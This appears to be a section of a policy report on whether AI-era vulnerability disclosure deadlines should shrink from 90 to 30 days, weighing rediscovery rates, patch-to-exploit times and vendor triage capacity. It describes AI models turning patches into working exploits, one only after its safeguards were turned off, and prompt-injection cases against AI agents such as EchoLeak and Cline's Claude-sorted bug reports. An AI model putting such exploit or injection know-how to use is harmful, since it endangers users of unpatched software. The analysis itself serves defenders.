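Giving a vendor more time is safe only while no attacker knows about the flaw. Several people now argue that AI has made such secrecy so unlikely that 90 days is too long. Rehberger asked for faster triage and fixes in August 2025 because attackers have AI too. In May 2026, Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, urged vendors to treat every critical report as an emergency on arrival and finders to press for shorter deadlines, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Project Zero and Anthropic gave similar reasons in November 2026 for moving to 30 days.

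Their combined argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People with AI tools quickly rediscover flaws that someone has already reported.
2. Attackers with AI tools can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours.
3. Vendors with AI tools can write fixes faster than before.
4. Long secrecy therefore mostly protects attackers, and vendors should have less time.

Rehberger and Anand mainly want vendors to work faster, which helps users even if only some of these premises are true. Project Zero and Anthropic will also publish sooner. That helps users only if the earlier date makes vendors finish earlier, or if users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw.

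Project Zero also has a practical reason. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Help Net Security quotes Silvanovich as saying that the parts of the old policy that needed a vendor's agreement were becoming unmanageable. This is a good reason for a fixed deadline, but it doesn't show that the deadline should be 30 days instead of 90.

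### How often other people find the same flaw

Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online shop without paying, and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also quotes a triager who sees waves of nearly identical reports within days of a first AI-assisted discovery. Since ten honest people had found the flaw before him, Anand asks how many others found it and kept quiet.

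Nobody knows how many people find a vulnerability and keep quiet, because they leave no record. Anand chose a striking case, and flaws that allow free purchases are an obvious target for bounty hunters, so the case may not be typical. Even so, it shows that someone who finds a vulnerability can no longer assume that nobody else has found it.

Rediscovery should also become more common as teams find more flaws. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that current tools can find, all equally easy to spot, and a researcher reports one of them. A second team that finds ten of these flaws has a 1% chance of finding hers, and one that finds 100 has a 10% chance. The chance is probably higher if the team uses models and prompts similar to hers.

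Both the number of finders and their output have grown. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 10,326 people and teams credited in CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, against 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the 2026 credits. Anthropic reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, but the passage quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* gives no figure.

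Some open-source developers would allow even less than 30 days. In May 2026, a contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) was tempted to assume that any flaw found with a language model is easy for others to find, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. According to Lbath and colleagues, Linux maintainers now ask people to treat a bug found with a language model as already public.

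Anand's example from Linux is Dirty Frag, a flaw found by the researcher Hyunwoo Kim. Kim agreed with Linux distributions to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. The case is good evidence that secrecy can fail but weak evidence for cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30, because even five days proved too long. It mainly shows that vendors need a way to protect users before a patch is ready.

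### What different rates of rediscovery imply

The value of a shorter deadline depends heavily on how often other people find the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND Corporation estimate that other people find about 5.7% of privately held zero-day flaws each year. If the risk is the same every day, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is 1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365), or 1.4%. Within 30 days it is 0.5%.

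Anand's case implies a very different rate. Ten more people found the shop's flaw in 42 days, or one every 4.2 days. If one finder in 20 is hostile, which is only a guess, a hostile finder arrives every 84 days on average. If hostile finders arrive at random, the chance of at least one within *t* days is 1 − e^(−t/84).

| Assumed rate | Hostile finder within 30 days | Hostile finder within 90 days |
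|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year, every finder hostile | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Ten finders in six weeks, 1 in 100 hostile | 7% | 19% |
| Ten finders in six weeks, 1 in 20 hostile | 30% | 66% |

A 30-day deadline reduces the risk of a hostile finder by less than one percentage point at the RAND rate and by 36 points at Anand's rate (the bottom row). Neither rate is a good guide to an ordinary flaw. The RAND estimate predates language models that can search code, and it covers flaws that people were keeping for their own use. Anand's rate comes from a single flaw that was unusually easy to find.

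The vendor often has better evidence than the finder of whether others have found a flaw, because its triage team sees duplicate reports. A finder can ask the vendor whether anyone else has reported hers. Duplicate reports, especially recent ones, are a much stronger reason to set a short deadline than any general estimate of how often flaws are rediscovered. They also give the vendor a reason to fix the flaw sooner.

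### How quickly a fix becomes an attack

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the versions of a program from before and after the fix, then work out how to exploit the old one. Anand used a model to do this with fixes for React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and had a working attack in 30 minutes. The attack could only take an application offline.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested this more systematically at Anthropic. They gave models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the program from before and after the change. It first had to write a file that crashed the old copy but not the new one. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, did this for 14 fixes, 13 of them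 within 40 minutes.

The model then had to turn the crash into an attack that read a secret file the program should not have been able to reach. Mythos Preview succeeded with eight flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8, which is publicly available, succeeded with two after the researchers turned off its safeguards.

In a harder test, the researchers used 21 Windows fixes without the source code. Mythos Preview built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues compared the model's speed with that of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates for companies. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices it manages, and forces a restart on day 11. The model finished all eight attacks well before then.

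These tests cover only one part of an attack. The Firefox attacks ran against the JavaScript engine on its own, so they did not have to get past the rest of the browser's defences. The researchers also told the model which changes were security fixes, whereas a real attacker watching a project's code must pick them out from routine changes. Attackers then have to find victims and avoid detection.

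Limiting access to the strongest models won't for long prevent attackers from using AI to exploit published fixes before users receive them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases. Mozilla had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the median wait between publishing a fix and sending it to users was 19 days.

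The evidence for this premise is therefore strong, but it mostly concerns what happens after a fix, and it doesn't show that vendors should have less time to write one. It does support Project Zero's decision to drop the extra 30 days of secrecy after a fix. Project Zero now treats the time from patch to attack as zero, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect" model of attackers. Users also need to install updates sooner, and open-source projects should release a fix as soon as they publish its code.

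Attackers who can build an attack from a patch in an hour can probably build one from a published report at least as fast, which makes it more dangerous to publish a flaw before its fix exists. A week before Dirty Frag, the security team Xint Code published another Linux flaw, Copy Fail, which it had found with an hour of AI scanning. Attackers were using it within days, according to The Decoder.

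### A flaw that several teams found

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* gives the dates. The security firm Calif reported the problem to the PHP team on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI independently traced it to the same cause. Wiz began investigating on 19 August and reported its findings on 24 August. On 17 October, someone tried to use the flaws against a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers. The PHP team released the fix on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

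Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* describes OpenAI as a collaborator, so there may have been two independent finders instead of three. Either way, two teams reported the same flaw within two weeks, which supports the claim about rediscovery. The exploitation attempt on 17 October is weaker evidence because Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws, and a leak would explain the attempt as well as rediscovery would.

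Secrecy still seems to have protected PHP's users for most of that time. Amazon recorded one early attempt, on day 67, against a decoy. On 20 October an anonymous forum user leaked some information. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The first confirmed break-ins came from a campaign that began on 23 October. The attackers broke into 25 servers, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026).

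Under a 30-day deadline, Calif would have published on 10 September, 41 days before the fix. Supporters of short deadlines can argue that the PHP team would have worked faster, and it might have, since it brought its announcement forward by a day after the leak. But writing the code does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the team had known of the underlying problem for two years without seeing its danger. The team also went back and forth over how to fix the problem without breaking other people's extensions. Prompt, accurate triage in 2024 would have helped users more than a shorter deadline in 2026.

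Many PHP users would not have benefited from an earlier fix. When the flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported.

### What public records show

If AI had already transformed attacks and repairs, the dates in public records should show it. Lbath and colleagues, at the US standards institute NIST and universities in France and the United States, looked for such changes. Their data include 304,028 CVE records published since 2018, but they used smaller sets to time fixes and attacks.

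The fix times come from a sample of 1,417 of the Zero Day Initiative's 14,738 advisories since 2016, spread evenly across the period, and from reports in Chrome's public bug tracker. Each advisory gives the dates of the report and the release. The attack times are the differences between the date of each CVE record and the dates when CISA listed the flaw as exploited and when attack code first became public. The table gives medians except in the fourth row.

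| What they measured | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to fix, Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 days in every year since 2016 | In the same range, but 148 days in the latest quarter |
| Report to fix, outside reports to Chrome | 50 days in 2020 to 2023, 44 in 2025 | 36 to 45 days |
| CVE record to CISA listing | 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022 | In the same range |
| Share listed on or before the day of the record | 24% to 30% in every year since 2022 | In the same range |
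| CVE record to first public attack code | 1 to 2 days in 2020 to 2025 | 5 days |

Lbath and colleagues conclude that neither fixes nor attacks have sped up noticeably. The 148-day figure exceeds the Zero Day Initiative's 120-day limit, but it comes from only 28 fixed cases in six weeks, too few to distinguish a real slowdown from chance. The steady medians are better evidence, and they are strong evidence against the idea that vendors in general already write fixes faster.

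Chrome's median time to fix a bug was 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general. The AI-credited reports may include better evidence or a suggested patch, or they may describe simpler flaws. According to ITPro, Silvanovich told critics that volunteer-run projects had fixed every bug Project Zero sent them in 2026 within 30 days, except for one that took 31. These examples show that 30 days is possible for well-written reports about ordinary code. More complex bugs may take longer, which is why OpenAI left its deadlines open.

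#### What the records can miss

The Zero Day Initiative sample shows how long vendors took to fix flaws, but it excludes flaws they never fixed and reports that credit an AI system. The attack figures cover CVE records published through mid-July 2026, so they would not show any attacks made possible by GLM 5.3, which came out in August.

Catalogues of exploited flaws also miss attacks that nobody notices, and few records name the tool an attacker used. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady times but cannot tell which is right. Defenders may have coped with more and worse flaws without slowing down, or attackers may not yet use these systems on a large scale. Attackers have at least begun to use them. In November, Google found an exposed server with a program called exploit_agent, built to look for flaws and turn them into attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's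 *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

Neither kind of timing measures rediscovery before a flaw is made public. CISA lists a flaw when it has reliable evidence of an attack, which may be long after the attacker found the flaw. An attacker who quietly used a flaw for two months before its CVE was published could appear in the records as having first attacked on the day of publication.

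#### Two figures that seem to show faster attacks

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measures the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack. Lbath and colleagues report that this time fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attacks began before the patch.

Supporters of shorter deadlines cite this figure, but most of the fall came before language models were finding flaws in real software. A few extreme cases can also pull the mean below zero even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is −7 days. The figure also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody attacked. It shows that attackers often exploit flaws before vendors fix them, but not that AI is the cause.

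The second figure comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which examined 495 flaws for which the firm first saw evidence of attacks in the first half of 2026. The median time from a CVE's publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. This seems to contradict Lbath and colleagues, but their median cannot reflect attacks that once came after 120 days and now come after 80, because they counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record.

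The median age of exploited flaws may have fallen because vendors and researchers published far more CVEs in 2026, so more of the flaws available to attackers were new. That would lower the median even if attackers took just as long with each flaw. Garrity's other figures are consistent with this explanation. Roughly 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days of publication, close to his counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The share attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%.

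Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has had a "real but modest" impact and that its promoters have exaggerated it. That is a fair reading of the first half of 2026, but most of these flaws became public only after someone had told a vendor, so the low rate cannot show how many of them attackers would have found without the disclosure.

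### What a shorter deadline costs

If a vendor misses the deadline, the flaw becomes public before users can patch it. Suppose the fix takes 100 days, which is within the Zero Day Initiative's usual range. Users would face a public, unfixed flaw for 10 days under a 90-day deadline and for 70 days under a 30-day deadline.

This comparison leaves out attackers who find the flaw while it is still secret. To include them, count the average number of days before the fix on which at least one attacker could use the flaw. The calculation makes these assumptions:

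- Hostile finders arrive at random at a constant rate *r* per day, and the first one keeps the flaw until the fix.
- Attackers can use the flaw from the day of publication.
- Users cannot protect themselves before the fix.

If the finder publishes on day *D* and the fix arrives on a later day *F*, the average is F − (1 − e^(−rD))/r. If the fix arrives on the deadline, only the secret period counts. The table uses the lowest and highest rates from the earlier table.

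| Assumed rate of hostile finders | 90-day deadline, fix on day 100 | 30-day deadline, fix on day 100 | 30-day deadline, fix on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 11 days | 70 days | Under 1 day |
| One every 84 days | 45 days | 75 days | 5 days |

If the fix takes 100 days either way, the shorter deadline leaves users worse off in both rows, whatever the rate of rediscovery. While the flaw is secret, there is some chance each day that no attacker has it, and under these assumptions publication removes that chance. Frequent rediscovery makes secrecy less useful, but it cannot by itself make early publication better.

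If the deadline makes the vendor finish on day 30, users gain a great deal, but they can still benefit if the fix comes somewhat later. With a hostile finder every 84 days, the 30-day deadline is better as long as the fix arrives before day 70. At the RAND rate, the fix has to arrive by about day 40.

There is some evidence that deadlines affect how fast vendors work. Vendors fixed about 85% of the flaws in Project Zero's reports within its 90-day deadline. The Zero Day Initiative gives them 120 days, and the yearly median time for its fixed cases has never fallen below 96 days. Many vendors probably plan their work around the date they are given. But the two programmes report different flaws to different companies, and Project Zero deals with many large vendors that have their own security teams. These figures therefore don't show whether a vendor that takes 100 days to make a difficult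 repair would finish it in 70 if given a shorter deadline.

Users may also be able to protect themselves after publication, for example by turning off a feature. If a hostile finder comes along every 84 days and the fix still takes 100 days, the two deadlines are equally good when half the users do this on the day of publication. At the RAND rate, 99% of users would have to do it. A finder who wants to publish before the fix should therefore first check whether she can offer users a practical way to protect themselves.

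### How far this applies to AI agents

Most of this evidence comes from browsers, operating systems and web servers. AI agents differ in how people find flaws, how attackers learn from fixes and how quickly vendors can protect users.

#### Rediscovery may be more common

People who look for flaws in AI agents often try the same few things, as the three similar reports to Windsurf showed. Other people had already told the vendor about at least two of the 13 flaws in the earlier table of repair times. An attacker needed no special AI tool to find such flaws.

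Two out of 13 is a rough figure, because the finders chose which cases to publish and may not have mentioned other duplicates, but it suggests that RAND's 5.7% a year is too low for AI agents. Even a 30-day deadline can be too long when the attack is simple, as in the Cline case, where the attacker struck 27 days after the report.

Attackers already target AI products. Garrity found that 28 of the 495 flaws were in such products. Attackers used flaws in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, to steal login details and install cryptocurrency miners. Digital Today reports that attackers used one Langflow flaw 20 hours after its disclosure. This evidence concerns attacks on published flaws in the software around a model, and it is little help in estimating how often attackers use prompt injection, which rarely gets a CVE and so seldom appears in such counts.

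#### A server fix gives less away

When a vendor fixes a vulnerability on its own server, attackers receive no new program to compare with the old one. They may notice that an attack has stopped working, but only if they already had it. The tests by Xiao and colleagues therefore have little bearing on assistants that run entirely on the vendor's servers.

The tests apply much better to coding agents that run on a developer's computer. Attackers can compare two versions of such an agent as easily as two versions of Firefox, and some of these agents are open source. Vendors of these agents have good reason to install updates automatically and to publish a fix's code only when the update is ready.

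#### No deadline can produce a cure for prompt injection

A vendor can close a particular leak in 30 days, but it cannot guarantee that its model will never obey hidden text. A finder who reports a prompt injection should therefore say which repair the deadline applies to, such as asking the user to approve email before it leaves the company. Otherwise the vendor may meet the deadline with a filter that blocks one wording of the attack, or ignore the deadline because the report seems to ask for something impossible.

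Judging by the earlier table of repair times, 30 days is realistic for most coding agents but not for Microsoft's general assistants. EchoLeak was an email attack that needed no click, and under a 30-day deadline its finder would have published it about four months before Microsoft finished the repair.

Vendors of hosted assistants can often protect users before a fix is ready by turning off the dangerous feature for everyone, such as automatic forwarding in an email assistant. Customers lose a convenient feature until then, and some businesses may depend on it.

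The researcher might ask the vendor to turn off or limit the dangerous feature within a week and to finish the repair within 90 days. If the vendor misses the first date, she can warn users to turn off sending and still withhold the hidden text. This addresses the strongest part of the argument for shorter deadlines, that someone else may soon find the same flaw, without giving attackers a working attack 70 days before the fix. It works only if the feature can be turned off. If the flaw is in a coding agent's basic ability to run commands, the vendor may be able to switch off only the whole product, and the researcher still has to weigh the two risks in the table.

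## Whether vendors can triage and fix faster

A shorter deadline helps users mainly if it makes the vendor release a fix sooner, and that depends on which steps take the most time. The vendor has to reproduce the flaw, check for duplicate reports, judge the severity, and write, test and ship a fix. AI has shortened some of these steps much more than others.

### Where the time goes

Some of the best public evidence comes from curl, a free data transfer program with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a report takes hours to days and that fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Better reports take longer to assess, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

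AI helps most with reproducing a flaw. Writing a working demonstration was once one of the hardest parts of a finder's job, but now takes "a prompt or two", as Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026). The same tools also produce repetitive reports hundreds of lines long, so triagers lose some of the saved time reading them. If an attack on an AI agent works only intermittently, the vendor can have a program repeat it several hundred times overnight, which gives a far more reliable result than an engineer trying it ten times.

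Removing duplicates is hard, even for a company with strong models that knows its own findings. In autumn 2026, Anthropic discovered that many flaws it had reported to open-source projects were duplicates of each other, and it lowered its published totals. Two prompt injections with quite different wording may leak data by the same route, so a vendor should compare the tools and permissions involved instead of the text.

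AI has done little to speed up judging severity. On 5 November 2026, curl received an email from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, listing 45 alleged vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so the suggested change would have created the flaw it warned about. Overall, 91% of the findings identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Part of that gap exists because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

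The evidence is most mixed on writing fixes. Many of the 45 reports included a suggested patch, and a few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the problem and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open 13 days after the email. Models have done better elsewhere. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the patches from one programme, and that OpenAI's Defense Factory, which writes fixes for partner companies, had to roll back only 0.53% of its fixes. The rollback figure is OpenAI's own, and a fix can be incomplete without anyone rolling it back.

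Someone still has to check that a fix works and breaks nothing else. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security calls this human-paced work even when AI supplies the patch. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. Incomplete fixes are now riskier because attackers can use AI tools to search newly announced fixes for omissions. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that researchers already do this as soon as the curl project announces a fix.

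A vendor might also let a model sort its incoming reports. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to the Openwall mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) objected that a model could discard a genuine report, leaving the flaw open. AI vendors face a further risk because a good report of a prompt injection contains a working attack on a language model. Cline's developers had Claude sort their bug reports, and an attacker got in through the title of one. A model can safely replay attacks and flag likely duplicates if it has no access to secrets, but a person should decide whether to close a report.

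### Anthropic's 5,087 reports

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. That rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it is more comparable to curl's 91% than to curl's 11%.

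Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 reports after an independent firm had reproduced each flaw, rated its severity and written the report. It had sent another 3,225 directly, without the same check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. These direct reports may include false positives.

Together the two routes delivered 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of them (71%) and, as far as Anthropic knew, fixed 629 (12%). A response can be as little as an acknowledgement. Delays also occur before maintainers hear of a flaw. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to send on many bugs that it or the firms have already confirmed, and it calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step".

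The 12% makes maintainers look slower than they are, because many reports were new. On 22 May, Luta Security recorded that Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports and maintainers had fixed 97, so more than two thirds of the November total went out in the following five months. Anthropic's public list includes nine already reported findings dated 31 October, two days before the November count. These were too recent to expect fixes.

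Recency doesn't fully explain the number of open reports. Even if all 629 fixes had been for the 1,596 reports that maintainers already had in May, about 60% of those reports would still have been open more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat lower, since the May count may include duplicates that Anthropic later removed, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing. But many reports had clearly been open for longer than 90 days.

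### Which reports get fixed

Lbath and colleagues compared Anthropic's two routes with other programmes. They count nine more firm-reviewed reports than the dashboard does, and nine fewer direct ones. For OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, automated testing systems that predate language models, the table counts only fixes made within 90 days. The other figures are running totals.

| Programme | Type | Reports | Share fixed |
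|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Built into the owner's workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, for the Linux kernel | Bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, firm-reviewed | Bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, on HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
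| Anthropic, direct | Bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Curated reports to outside maintainers fared much better (58% to 94%) than bulk reports (5% to 26%). Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the route alone cannot explain the gap. Age matters a good deal because the Project Zero figure dates from February 2022, when its oldest reports were about three years old, while many of Anthropic's were only weeks old in November 2026.

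OSS-Fuzz and syzbot allow a slightly fairer comparison, because both are automated and both figures stop at 90 days. By then, 71% of OSS-Fuzz's reports and 26% of syzbot's had been fixed. Bulk reports therefore had low fix rates before AI bug finding, and reports may do better when they arrive as part of a project's normal work. That explanation is a guess, because the Linux kernel, which syzbot tests, is also unlike most of the projects that OSS-Fuzz tests. Projects may also lose interest in reports they asked for. Curl asked to join OSS Scanner, but after seeing how trivial the 45 findings were, Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider.

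### Objections to shorter deadlines

Security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers under this pressure will "burn out and give up", ITPro reported. Some vendors that Project Zero consulted similarly feared that companies unable to meet a harsh deadline might stop trying, according to Help Net Security.

Curl shows how heavy the triage load can get. In May 2026, Willison quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his working hours. By October, curl was getting about ten reports a day for a while, according to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026). At that rate, assessment alone would occupy five people full time if each report took four hours.

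Moussouris argues that most organisations have neglected triage, impact assessment, repair and testing for decades, and that AI has only exposed this neglect. If she is right, an earlier disclosure date won't remove the bottleneck, but vendors can improve without better AI. Her firm says it cut Zoom's case load by 37% within weeks in 2020, though it sells this service and gives few details.

If a vendor receives 12 reports a day, can finish 10, and handles them in order of arrival, its queue grows by two reports a day. A report that arrives on day 150 then waits 30 days before anyone starts on it, and one that arrives on day 450 waits 90 days. A longer deadline only postpones the point at which the vendor starts missing it. But if one report in ten is serious and the vendor takes those first, it can start on every serious report almost at once, even as the queue of other reports grows.

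This works only if the vendor can identify the serious reports without much work. Stenberg's experience with curl suggests that vendors can, at least for ordinary software, because the project could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below high severity. He therefore changed curl's rules, and since 26 October the project has asked finders to report low and medium flaws in public and has kept only high and critical ones secret. Stenberg accepts that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share it. Bachmeyer adds that keeping a flaw secret takes work, which can delay the patch. Handling minor flaws in public therefore frees people to work on serious ones, much as Anthropic's longer deadline for minor flaws does.

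### How far the replies answer them

Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys called the vendors' complaint fair, but said the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline". That argument is convincing for a serious flaw that attackers are likely to find, but less so for much of curl's queue, which involves strange combinations of options that Stenberg thinks no real application would ever use.

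Anthropic's policy offers more practical concessions, including a promise not to send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a pace. The curl project received 45 findings in one email, but it had signed up for the scanner, whose findings carry no deadline. Stenberg filed them over several days to spread them out. The promise covers only Anthropic's findings, and no finder can control how many others are reporting to the same project.

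Anthropic also says that a person has generally reviewed each finding and that the company includes a candidate patch when it has one. Review moves work from the maintainer to the finder, who is usually better paid for it. Firm-reviewed reports were fixed more often, 25% against 5%, which is consistent with review helping, although differences in severity and age could produce the same gap. Good patches help maintainers, but poor ones give them more to read. curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time, partly because many AI-assisted ones were poor.

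The 14-day extension is for maintainers who are already making progress, so it doesn't help a project that hasn't got to the report yet. Project Zero offers no extension but phases in its dates until January 2028. A company can use that time to hire and reorganise, which a volunteer project mostly can't. Project Zero's strongest reply is the quality of its reports. Its policy assumes that they are readable, reproducible and serious, and accepts that vendors can reasonably treat poor reports differently. How quickly volunteer projects fixed the bugs in its 2026 reports is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they can handle the thousands of reports that come from elsewhere.

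### What carries over to AI companies

Large companies also have too many flaws to fix. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026, but doesn't give the number they fixed.

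Vendors with money can increase their capacity to fix bugs. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox through most of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to Willison. It searched its own code with tools its engineers had tuned to filter out noise, so they could use the findings. It also put other work aside, and its technology chief, Bobby Holley, warned that teams may have to "reprioritize everything else". It is unclear whether a company could keep that up for a year.

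An AI company that runs its product on its own servers has further advantages over curl, because it can replay a reported conversation, search its logs for other victims, turn off a feature for everyone and release a fix without waiting for customers to install it. The workload objection is therefore weak when such a company takes weeks to reply, reproduce an attack or limit a dangerous tool. The objection is stronger for the fix itself, since Microsoft needed about five months to fix EchoLeak despite having ample money.

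The judgement about severity carries over almost unchanged, and may be harder for AI agents because the vendor must also decide whether the model's behaviour was "expected". That decision needs someone with the authority to call a popular feature unsafe. Many AI products come from small firms or open-source projects that build on another company's model. They have curl's staffing problem and may also have to wait for the model's maker.

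### A schedule for the first 30 days

The schedule below is for a serious flaw in a product like the email assistant. It counts days from when the report arrives. Himanshu Anand also says in The Decoder that the clock starts with the report, not the triage meeting. The count includes weekends because disclosure deadlines do, so 30 days contain only about 21 working days.

| Time | What the vendor does | Basis for the time |
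|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Records the arrival and starts an automatic replay of the attack in a test account | Suggestion |
| Hour 24 | Searches its logs for signs that attackers have used the flaw | Suggestion |
| 24 hours after learning of an attack | Sends the EU's early warning, if the product falls under the Cyber Resilience Act | Law |
| Business day 1 to 3 | Has a named person reply to the finder | Policy: one day at Microsoft, two to three in CISA's guidance |
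| Day 3 | Decides whether the report is real and new, how serious it is, and who owns the repair | Suggestion |
| Day 7 | Turns off or limits the dangerous feature | Suggestion for most flaws. If attackers are using the flaw, Anthropic and Project Zero publish on about this day |
| Day 10 | Chooses the repair and tells the finder which release will contain it | Suggestion |
| Day 15 | Checks that the finder has had a reply | Policy: Anthropic aims to call in a coordinator after 15 days of silence |
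| Day 20 | Gives the finder a test version and asks for more time if it needs it | Suggestion. Anthropic may grant 14 days |
| Day 25 | Releases the fix and the advisory | Suggestion |
| Day 30 | Expects the finder to publish | Policy: Anthropic for critical and high flaws from 2027, Project Zero for all its reports from 2028 |

Microsoft usually decides within two US business days whether to open a case, so a day 3 target is ambitious but plausible. Meeting it depends on the replay having run several hundred times by then. If the attack has succeeded even twice, the engineer can treat it as real.

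Day 7 matters most to users. If the vendor has already stopped the assistant from sending mail to outside addresses by then, missing day 25 is less serious, because a finder who publishes on day 30 exposes much less. A vendor with nothing in place by day 7 depends on the repair going well. When customers have to install the fix, the five days between release and publication are very short, so the vendor should push the update automatically or release it earlier. When the fix is entirely on the vendor's servers, the vendor can use those five days for more testing.

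The email assistant's vendor took nine days to triage the vulnerability and released its fix on day 41. Triage by day 3 would save six days. To release by day 25, the vendor must also cut the time between triage and release from 32 days to 22. AI can draft the change that makes the add-in ask before sending mail, which may save several of those ten days. Cutting the finder's test would be the wrong way to save the rest, because the vendor learned from that test that the assistant could still leak the same text through a calendar invitation.
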